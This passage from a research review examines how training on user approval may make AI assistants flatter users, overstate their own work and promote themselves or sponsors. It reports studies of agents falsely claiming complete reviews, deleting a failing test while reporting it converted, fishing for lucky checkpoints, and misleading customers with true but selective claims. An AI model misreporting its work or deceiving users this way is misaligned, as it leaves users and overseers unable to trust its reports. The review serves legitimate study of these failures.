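| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 81% |

If the reward also gives frank answers a lead of 0.5 for being correct, the net lead of flattery becomes −0.14, and at β = 0.1 its share falls below 3 per cent. Strong training therefore amplifies whichever kind of answer has the higher total score, even if the margin is small, rather than flattery as such.

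Scores vary among flattering answers and among frank ones, so the comparison is between the averages of e^(r/β) for the two kinds. When β is small, the highest-scoring answers dominate these averages. A few very persuasive flattering answers could then make flattery more common even if a typical flattering answer scored below a typical frank one. Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it.

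The model also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which rarely happens. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much amplification occurs in practice, and their results are mixed. When Sharma and colleagues trained a language model against Claude 2's preference model, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less common. The formula would predict this if flattery had a higher total score than the alternative in some situations and a lower one in others.

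Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced people with an AI judge that scored answers by a written rubric. They chose 20 values that might lead a judge to favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, another language model wrote one rubric promoting it and one promoting its opposite. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model separately on each rubric and tested how often it failed to challenge claims that needed correcting.

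After 1,000 training steps, models trained to promote the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, and those trained on the opposites did so in 36.9 per cent. The gap grew steadily with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3 after 1,000. But a model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9 per cent, so rubrics chosen for their tendency to reward flattery raised the rate by only two points. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions.

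That experiment shows that training can amplify a judge's preference for agreement, but the judge wasn't a user. Meta's experiment with heart reactions did use real users' approval, and it made the model more cheerful. Isley and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to affirm users' incorrect beliefs. These last two experiments suggest that rewarding hearts could produce sycophancy by making models warmer, but neither experiment tested whether it does.

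### What the model knows about the user

A model can also become more flattering without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect depended on whose profile it was.

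Storing details about a user over a long conversation can also make a chatbot more likely to mirror the user's views, according to Penn State's account of research done there and at MIT. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a long conversation containing personal details raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, while an equally long one about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

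These results make it harder to attribute all chatbot flattery to approval rewards. For example, the change to memory now looks like a credible part of the reason GPT‑4o flattered users after its April 2025 update. The two explanations are compatible. A model could learn from approval rewards to agree with users, then use a profile of the user to work out what that person would like to hear.

Before the researchers added any profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent. Training on human preferences is common among the models' developers, so if it encourages flattery, some of them have found ways to counteract it.

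### Warmth is not the same as agreement

Isley and colleagues argue that some tests of sycophancy penalise good manners. Psychologists call it conversational receptiveness when someone shows they understand another person's view but remains willing to disagree. When asked about a poem it considers bad, a receptive model might say that it can see why the user likes the poem but that the poem has important flaws, whereas a sycophantic model would call the poem excellent.

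Some tests have trouble telling sycophancy from receptiveness, because they count validation, indirectness and a positive tone as signs of sycophancy. Isley and colleagues looked at replies to people whom Reddit users had blamed for a dispute, and scored only the replies that also blamed the person. The more receptive replies got higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.64. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the human replies to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 98 per cent of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose substantially.

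The 200 participants rated the rewritten replies 1.5 points higher than the human originals on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who blamed that person preferred the rewrites just as strongly, so they weren't simply taking the person's side. Hruschka and Appel (2026) report a related benefit from online experiments with 1,035 Americans. When a chatbot listened actively during a political conversation, people showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to talk with people who held opposing opinions.

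So a higher rating for a warmer answer doesn't necessarily mean the reward has gone wrong. The criticism applies less to Cheng and colleagues' main results, which depend on whether a model endorsed the user's actions, not on how polite it was. In one experiment, they varied tone separately from the verdict, and a friendly style didn't significantly affect whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Sun and Wang (2025) likewise treat a model's stance and its demeanour as separate dimensions of sycophancy.

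Isley and colleagues measured deference separately from warmth by describing each dispute twice, once as the user's own story and once from a neutral third-person perspective. A model scores above 0.5 if it tends to blame the user less when the user is the one asking. GPT‑5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no favouritism, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Cheng and colleagues' test measures something different, because a model that excuses everyone would score 0.5 on Isley and colleagues' test but would still clear many people whom Reddit users had blamed in Cheng and colleagues' test. The newer models may also be better.

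A model can still become more deferential as it becomes warmer. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, meaning it favoured the user noticeably more often than it disfavoured them. Gemini's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. The increase almost disappeared when each model first gave its own judgement and then used a separate tool to rewrite the answer in a more receptive style. A reward for approval doesn't separate judgement from style, because a single rating covers both.

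### Users who notice

Some people find flattery irritating, but others can recognize it and still enjoy it. In *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, Caddy (2026) describes disliking the praise and then meeting people who love it, including one who found the AI sycophantic but still enjoyed the "dopamine hits".

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, complained that none of the studies they reviewed had measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. Later experiments have partly filled that gap. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study rated how much their AI validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched the versions the researchers had assigned. On average, participants liked the flattering AI even though they could tell it was validating them.

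In the experiment where people chose among three AIs, 45 per cent preferred the neutral or the challenging one. Their ratings would push training away from flattery, but if a company averages everyone's ratings into one reward, the majority's preference can still prevail. Flattery may also influence sceptical users. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but flattery changed their judgement of the dispute just as much.

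### Flattery before preference training

A language model first learns to imitate human writing, in which people often agree with each other, so it may be somewhat sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences. Consistent with this, some forms of sycophancy became less common as Sharma and colleagues trained against Claude 2's preference model, so those forms must have been present already. Isley and colleagues made two models more deferential just by instructing them to be receptive, which suggests that models associate warmth with agreement even when they aren't being rewarded for it.

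Imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39 per cent of the answers that took a side, and models did so in roughly 87 per cent. Models that only imitated this kind of advice should have disagreed with users much more often. But people on Reddit answer strangers in public, and models also learn from private letters in novels, customer service scripts and other polite writing, so part of the gap could come from imitating different people. A cleaner test would measure one model's sycophancy before preference training and again after each stage, using the same questions and scoring only cases where the user is wrong.

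## Making its own work look better than it is

Besides flattering the user, an assistant can make its own work look better than it is by sounding more certain than it has reason to be, not mentioning an error, or reporting that it has finished a job when it hasn't. A false report only helps its rating if the rater can't see what happened, which is often the case because users see a model's messages but not what its tools did.

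### What the rater can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when people rate behaviour they only partly see. They distinguish the work's actual value to the rater from its apparent value, given what she can see. The difference is her overestimation error if the work looks better than it is, and her underestimation error if it looks worse. Training on her ratings favours whatever looks best to her.

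The paper defines two failures by comparing the system's behaviour with the behaviour that is truly best for the rater. Deceptive inflation means that the system looks better to her and her average overestimation is larger. Overjustification means that her average underestimation is smaller but the work is worth less to her, because the system has put too much effort into proving its merits.

Suppose the shop's refund function works 70 per cent of the time. To the customer with the broken kettle, a prompt refund is worth 10 points, a refund that a colleague sorts out the following week is worth 6, and a missing refund that nobody is working on is worth 0. When she reads that her refund is on its way, she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance it will arrive, so she values the message at 7 points.

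In a second shop, the function always works, but she has the same 70 per cent trust in a short confirmation. A full account of every step would convince her completely but take up 2 points' worth of her time.

| What the assistant does | Worth to the customer | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| First shop: reports failures and passes them to a colleague | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| First shop: always announces a refund | 7 | 7 |
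| Second shop: confirms the refund in one line | 10 | 7 |
| Second shop: adds a full account of every step | 8 | 8 |

In the first shop, the assistant that hides failures gets higher ratings, a case of deceptive inflation. The customer correctly expects 70 per cent of that assistant's refunds to arrive. But she trusts an honest assistant's announcements no more than a dishonest one's, because she can't tell which assistant she has. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater were perfectly rational and knew exactly how the system behaved.

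In the second shop, the ratings favour the long account, which is overjustification. The short message would look better if she trusted it more than 80 per cent. But in the first shop, honesty looks better only if she trusts announcements less than 60 per cent, so with these invented numbers, no single level of trust prevents both failures.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, at least one of the two failures must occur. How good the work looks minus how good it is equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Behaviour that looks better but is worse makes this difference larger, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen.

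The theorem assumes unlimited feedback from a rater who judges consistently by what she believes. It also leaves out systems that tell the rater directly how the work went. The paper's example is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of a log, though the refund example fits the theory if the assistant's message counts as part of what happened. In small simulations of the software example, the agent began to hide errors at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted.

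### Convincing people who are trying to check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In their reading task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one copy with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a small coding model wrote solutions to puzzles.

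The evaluators judged answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct judgements, so they had good reason to be careful. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

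| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were not making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

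Before training, the reading model often argued for a wrong answer by contradicting itself or citing irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own test cases. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same puzzle passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

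Wen and colleagues also trained models from the same starting point with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the original rewards. This is the most useful comparison for separating the effect of rewarding approval from the effect of training in general.

In the reading task, however, the correctness reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so the model had little incentive to make its argument more persuasive. The comparison shows that models get better at persuasion when the reward depends on it. It doesn't show how honest the arguments would be if the reward depended on whether they were true.

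The programming result isn't strictly about approval, because no person's reaction entered the training. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, having noticed that evaluators wrote about two simple tests themselves. This was an outcome reward with a poor check, and the model learned to get past people who check in the same way.

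### Telling customers what they hope to hear

A shopping assistant can make its search look more successful by claiming to have found what the customer wanted. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated marketplace in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that disregards whether it is true. In the simulation, the customer asks for a feature, such as 5G support, but can see only prices. The assistant has data on each product, sometimes with gaps.

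The researchers focused on the cheapest product because customers are happiest to hear that it has the feature. They compared a small Llama model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model said the product had the feature.

| What the product data showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
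| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 per cent of responses got the top satisfaction rating, far more than before.

The model might simply have become worse at reading the data. To check, Liang and colleagues put the question to it separately as multiple choice and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then measured indifference to truth as

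1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between those beliefs and what the model told customers. A value of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the value by 0.285. The model's beliefs had changed much less than its willingness to report them.

Some of the most harmful statements were literally true. Liang and colleagues use the word paltering for true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Checking individual statements for accuracy would miss paltering. The researchers estimated how much each kind of statement reduced the value of what customers chose. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

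The experiment did not include a model trained on a different reward, so some other part of the training may have caused the change. But general damage to the model should have produced errors in both directions, and these errors were overwhelmingly in the direction that pleases customers. The effect may also be much smaller elsewhere. Misleading language of various kinds increased by 27 to 58 per cent in the marketplace, but by only about 4 to 10 per cent on two broader sets of questions. An AI judge produced those figures using categories on which human readers hardly agreed. The findings about the assistant's marketplace claims are more reliable because the product data show whether it had grounds for them.

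### Confident and long answers

Users who can't check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. Wen and colleagues cite research on people approving flawed answers that are assertive (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) or wordy (Kabir and colleagues, 2023).

Whether a confident tone pays depends on how often users check. Suppose that sounding certain adds u points to a rating, but a user who catches a confident mistake takes off L points. If the answer is right with probability p and users check a share c of answers, certainty raises the average rating when

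u > c·(1 − p)·L

With u = 0.5, L = 4 and a 60 per cent chance of being right, sounding certain increases the AI's expected approval as long as users check fewer than about 31 per cent of answers. Programmers who run the code they get may check more than that, but people who ask for medical or legal information probably don't, at least not before they rate the answer.

Reward models can also learn to favor longer answers. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model against a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The model's answers became longer and worse. In the refund example, the extra length at least gave the customer some true information, but a reward model may score length highly even when it adds no information.

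Not every approval signal favours longer answers. Training Meta's chatbot on heart reactions hardly changed the length of its answers, while the version of Llama 4 that Meta customised for Chatbot Arena wrote noticeably longer ones. People leave hearts in casual conversation, where a long answer is often unwelcome. On the Arena, they compare answers side by side, and the longer one can look more thorough.

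### Guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing always pays, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a wrong answer costs w points, guessing pays only when

p > w/(1 + w)

which is 50 per cent when a mistake costs one point. Training on ordinary test scores therefore encourages guessing without anyone's approval being involved.

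Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that takes off points for wrong answers. The firm also reports how often each model guesses when it doesn't know, measured as the share of questions it answered wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it didn't get right. In one of the firm's listings, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but wasn't among the leaders in accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 per cent, and an overall score of 43. If each wrong answer takes off as much as a right one adds, that score implies about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the model guessed on roughly 73 per cent of the questions it didn't get right.

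A guessing rate doesn't measure how many mistakes a user will see, because a model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer occasions to guess. A model that answered only 20 per cent of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 30 per cent of the rest would also give 24 wrong answers per 100 questions.

A high rate also doesn't show which reward produced it, because an approval reward and an ordinary test score would both raise the rate.

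### Reporting work that didn't happen

Companies increasingly use models as agents that work for long periods and then write a summary. Most users don't read the full record of what the agent did, so they are in much the same position as the customer waiting for her refund. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such summaries with the record. They gave 12 agents five reviewing jobs, such as checking a payments service before release or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped each review. The files were small enough for every model to read in full.

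The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the summary was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of those: claimed to be complete | Of those: gap not mentioned |
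|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% |

Grok rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap in its review, so a test that checked only for false statements would have made it seem the most honest of the five. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A developer who relied on a summary that falsely claimed a complete review could release software with a known kind of fault in a file that nobody had opened.

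Developers have noticed this problem in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (reports that companies publish on a model's abilities and risks) for its Claude 5 models include a measure of false claims of completion. In one of them, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents, helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

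Serious cases appear to be much rarer in everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. Its private reasoning mentioned the deletion, but the part of its summary about the tests listed them as converted.

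By comparison, about 55 per cent of all runs in Smyth and colleagues' test ended with a misleading summary. The figures are compatible because Transluce counted only severe cases and most coding sessions don't depend on an agent opening every file in a long list. Smaller misstatements still take time to deal with. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) analyses false reports that agents later admitted to, from one of the collections of sessions Transluce used. Overstated success was the most common kind, and dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes.

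Agents also oversell research. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol to invent a better method of training language models. Neither came close to a recent human method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a lucky good result more likely. Fable wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

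Both write-ups also gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say this part wasn't directly untrue, which makes it a good example of paltering. They leave open how much the inflated results reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

### Whether approval is the cause

An approval reward could explain overclaiming, but other causes could explain it too. Agents also learn shortcuts from rewards that don't depend on human reactions. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every leading model tested on hard programming problems tried to find the existing solution instead of solving the problem itself, and attributed this to training that rewarded passing tests.

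A reward for passing tests explains cheating on the tests better than it explains a false summary. A program that checks code doesn't read the agent's message to the user, so the message can't raise the score. A false claim to have read every file would raise the score only if the grader read and believed it. The grader could be a user, a paid annotator, or another language model. According to the study of false work reports, evaluators who give credit for stated success may reward the report rather than the work.

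Lang and colleagues' theory applies to all of these judges because it depends on what the judge can see, not whether the judge is a user. If an AI judge that reads only the final summary replaced users' ratings, the model would therefore still have an incentive to make its work look better than it is. A reward based only on the outcome would remove that incentive but, as with the kettle refund, wouldn't reward the model for admitting a failure.

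Some overclaiming may arise without being rewarded. Human writing contains far more summaries of finished reviews than admissions that the reviewer skipped files, so a model that imitates such writing will tend to claim completeness. Instructions can also increase overclaiming without any further training. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, unsupported claims became much more frequent in several of them, rising by at least 26 percentage points in GPT‑4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

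The experiments that come closest to isolating the effect of approval all used small models. Wen and colleagues ran the best of them, a reading task in which they compared rewards based on human judgement with a reward for correctness. Liang and colleagues compared one model before and after training for satisfaction. A third experiment used feedback from simulated users to train the booking assistant that learned to report successful bookings after an error. None of the 2026 studies of commercial agents could make such a comparison, because it would require training copies of the same agent on different rewards, and that takes access to the model's weights. Four of the 12 agents in Smyth and colleagues' test run on models with public weights, so outside researchers could try the comparison on those.

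## Promoting itself over rivals and other sources of help

An assistant can also raise its standing with users by making the alternatives look worse. If the shop's support assistant criticises the shop's telephone support, customers may think better of the assistant's help and return to it. Researchers have found chatbots favouring their own names and, less consistently, their makers. Most of what they know about the causes concerns the instructions a model receives, and very little concerns the role of user approval.

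### Recommending itself

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure such behaviour. It uses 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulation, some written by hand and the rest generated by language models from those examples. One category, brand bias, covers any answer that makes the chatbot's own company or product look better, such as a Meta model putting Meta's Llama first when asked to rank chatbots. The 14 models tested, all since superseded, showed brand bias in 29 per cent of their answers on average, with rates from 1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 64 per cent for GPT‑4.

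Because the prompts were written to elicit the behaviour, these figures don't show how common it was in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues also conclude that companies explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, but testing a model's answers can't show what its maker intended. GPT‑4 may have praised ChatGPT because ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot and much of the training text praised it. If so, other companies' models would have praised it too, but DarkBench scored each model only on how it treated its own maker.

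In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend a brand in each of 42 categories, including AI assistants. For assistants, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15 per cent. Claude's general reputation can't explain a gap that large. But the favouritism didn't extend to products other than chatbots. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did, which is hard to explain if Google trained them to sell its products.

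### A preference that follows the name

A model can favour itself only if something identifies which model it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered by accident how much this matters. They ran 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models, mostly using a word-association task. The prompt gives the model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asks it to write one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would pair its own name with pleasant words, and its rival's with unpleasant ones, about half the time.

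On their public websites, GPT‑4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured themselves. When Lehr and colleagues repeated the GPT‑4o test through the interface that software developers use, the preference disappeared. That interface leaves out the website's standing instructions, which apparently begin by stating that the model is ChatGPT. So the researchers added one line saying which model it was, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The table shows how often GPT‑4o's word pairings favoured GPT.

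| How the researchers queried GPT‑4o | Against Gemini | Against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98% | 90% |
| Developers' interface, no identity given | 53% | 51% |
| Told that it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| Told that it was the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The false identity didn't always reverse the preference. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was ChatGPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 99 to 56 per cent. But models also came to favour an invented model called Kingo when told that they were Kingo, although their training data couldn't have contained any praise of it.

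If users' ratings had taught GPT‑4o to speak well of GPT by name, the preference should have survived without the identity line. Training seems instead to have taught it to speak well of whatever it takes itself to be. When the task used words such as "me" and "them" instead of names, two models favoured "me" even without being given an identity. They could have learned this from user approval, since users may like an assistant that sounds sure of its worth. They could equally have learned it from human writing, because people tend to speak well of themselves. Lehr and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

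The paper argues that the models weren't just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. I don't find this decisive, since a model playing the role of ChatGPT could still fail to be neutral about ChatGPT.

The preference also affected practical judgements, though much less. In one test, the models rated a candidate for a marketing job who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT‑4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to the candidate who praised ChatGPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. Other tests involved security software and a hospital chatbot that ran on one model or another. In 20 of the 24 comparisons, the models significantly favoured the side that matched their assigned identity. Some exceptions occurred even when a model was told its true identity.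 Gemini, for example, rated a hospital chatbot powered by Claude slightly safer than one powered by Gemini. Most of the differences were below a quarter of a point, so they would matter mainly when the options were close.

### Advice that changes with the maker's name

Users sometimes ask a chatbot for advice that involves its maker. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers should not depend on which company is named. In one, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

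A wish to please the user can't explain this, because the user hopes the bubble will last whichever company she names. But she might want to know about that company in particular. Betley and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they showed the model a sceptical tweet that tagged one company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI through language models. The pattern was similar.

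Their third test is the most realistic. A user with an interesting job has an offer of better-paid but duller work, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to take the dull one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured taking the new job more when the offer came from Anthropic. Each summary might be accurate, so a user who checked the papers would find nothing wrong. When Anthropic had made the offer, Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 per cent of its answers, while the other models hardly ever mentioned one.

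The biases were generally small. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the tests may be better at finding Claude's biases than those of other models. A neutral result from a GPT model may mean that it has no preference for OpenAI, or that it is better at keeping such a preference out of its answers.

The researchers suggest the difference could come from the documents companies use to shape their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses the company's mission and describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, while OpenAI's Model Spec says revenue for OpenAI should not be a goal in itself. The constitution also says Claude shouldn't privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people, so a pro-Anthropic bias would be unintended. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by training the same model on each document.

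Approval rewards explain the pattern less well. Users have no obvious reason to rate an answer higher for favouring Anthropic, and if training on approval generally made models favour their makers, Gemini should not have leaned against Google. Gemini's forecast also shows how little we can infer about advice from a word-association test, given how strongly earlier Gemini models favoured their own name.

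### Models as judges of their own work

Developers increasingly use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and train other models on the verdicts. A judge that favoured its own answers could pass its habits on to those models without any user's approval. Early studies found that models rated their own writing higher, but this may also be because the same standards shape a model's writing and its judgements, or because its answers are better than its rivals'.

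Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models select story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model then scored all the selections without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average, but the other models often scored those selections highly too. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that used just two adjacent scores for more than four-fifths of their ratings. After these changes, models scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher on a seven-point scale.

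The researchers then labeled selections as the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Judges gave their own selections an average score of 4.92 when these were labeled as their own and 4.50 when labeled as another model's. They gave other models' selections 4.91 and 4.48, respectively. So the judges responded to the label rather than to who had made the selection, much as GPT‑4o did when the researchers changed its identity.

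Recent work also casts doubt on the idea that judges recognise and reward themselves. According to Chae and colleagues, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes almost 90 per cent of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that models liked model-written text in general, with no detectable extra liking for their own.

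Visible labels can still bias AI judges. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to mathematical questions, all written by one model but labelled at random with the names of four. Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37 per cent of the time and the one labelled GPT‑4o 26 per cent, where chance would give 25. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured GPT‑4o on general questions but not on the mathematical ones. In a test on the general questions, telling the agents to read only the questions and answers removed the bias, so developers who use AI judges can easily avoid the problem by hiding the names.

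### Sponsors and advertising

A company can also tell its assistant what to promote. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and suggested, without requiring it, that they prioritise certain sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time when another was available at nearly half the price. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent.

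Some of the instructions' effects worked against keeping users reliant on the assistant. Gemini 3 Pro recommended a sponsor's service in 31 per cent of cases where it could have solved the user's problem itself. GPT‑5.1 recommended a sponsor's predatory loans in 71 per cent of relevant conversations. These experiments involved no ratings or return visits, so a line of instructions is enough to produce promotion.

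Real advertising can be kept separate from a model's answers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026), over 100,000 advertisers have used ChatGPT, which has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes ChatGPT's ads as appearing below its answers, whereas Google can also place ads above its AI Overviews and, in some markets, inside them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate system selects ChatGPT's ads. This separation means that an advertiser's payment needn't affect what the model writes, although the model could still favour products for reasons it learned elsewhere.

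Product design also affects how a recommendation sounds. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), working from the Netherlands, submitted 117 real shopping questions to chatbots three times each. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79 per cent of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 2 per cent for Google's AI Overviews. A personal recommendation may encourage people to rely on the chatbot, though the study didn't measure that. The study also found that ChatGPT's website and developers' interface shared only 12 per cent of the web domains they displayed for the same question. This finding and the vanishing preference in Lehr and colleagues' test are reasons to be cautious about any study that queries models only through the developers' interface.

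Even without a sponsor, models favour certain brands. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each included their favourite in their top five recommendations in 70 to 76 per cent of responses. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models writing code favoured certain providers, such as Google, and sometimes replaced a service in the user's code with one from a favoured provider. Training text probably explains part of this. According to *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose well-known brands almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but these brands lost that advantage once there was any difference in quality. A chatbot's reputation may therefore matter most when a user asks which chatbot to use without saying what for.

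### Whether users would reward promotion

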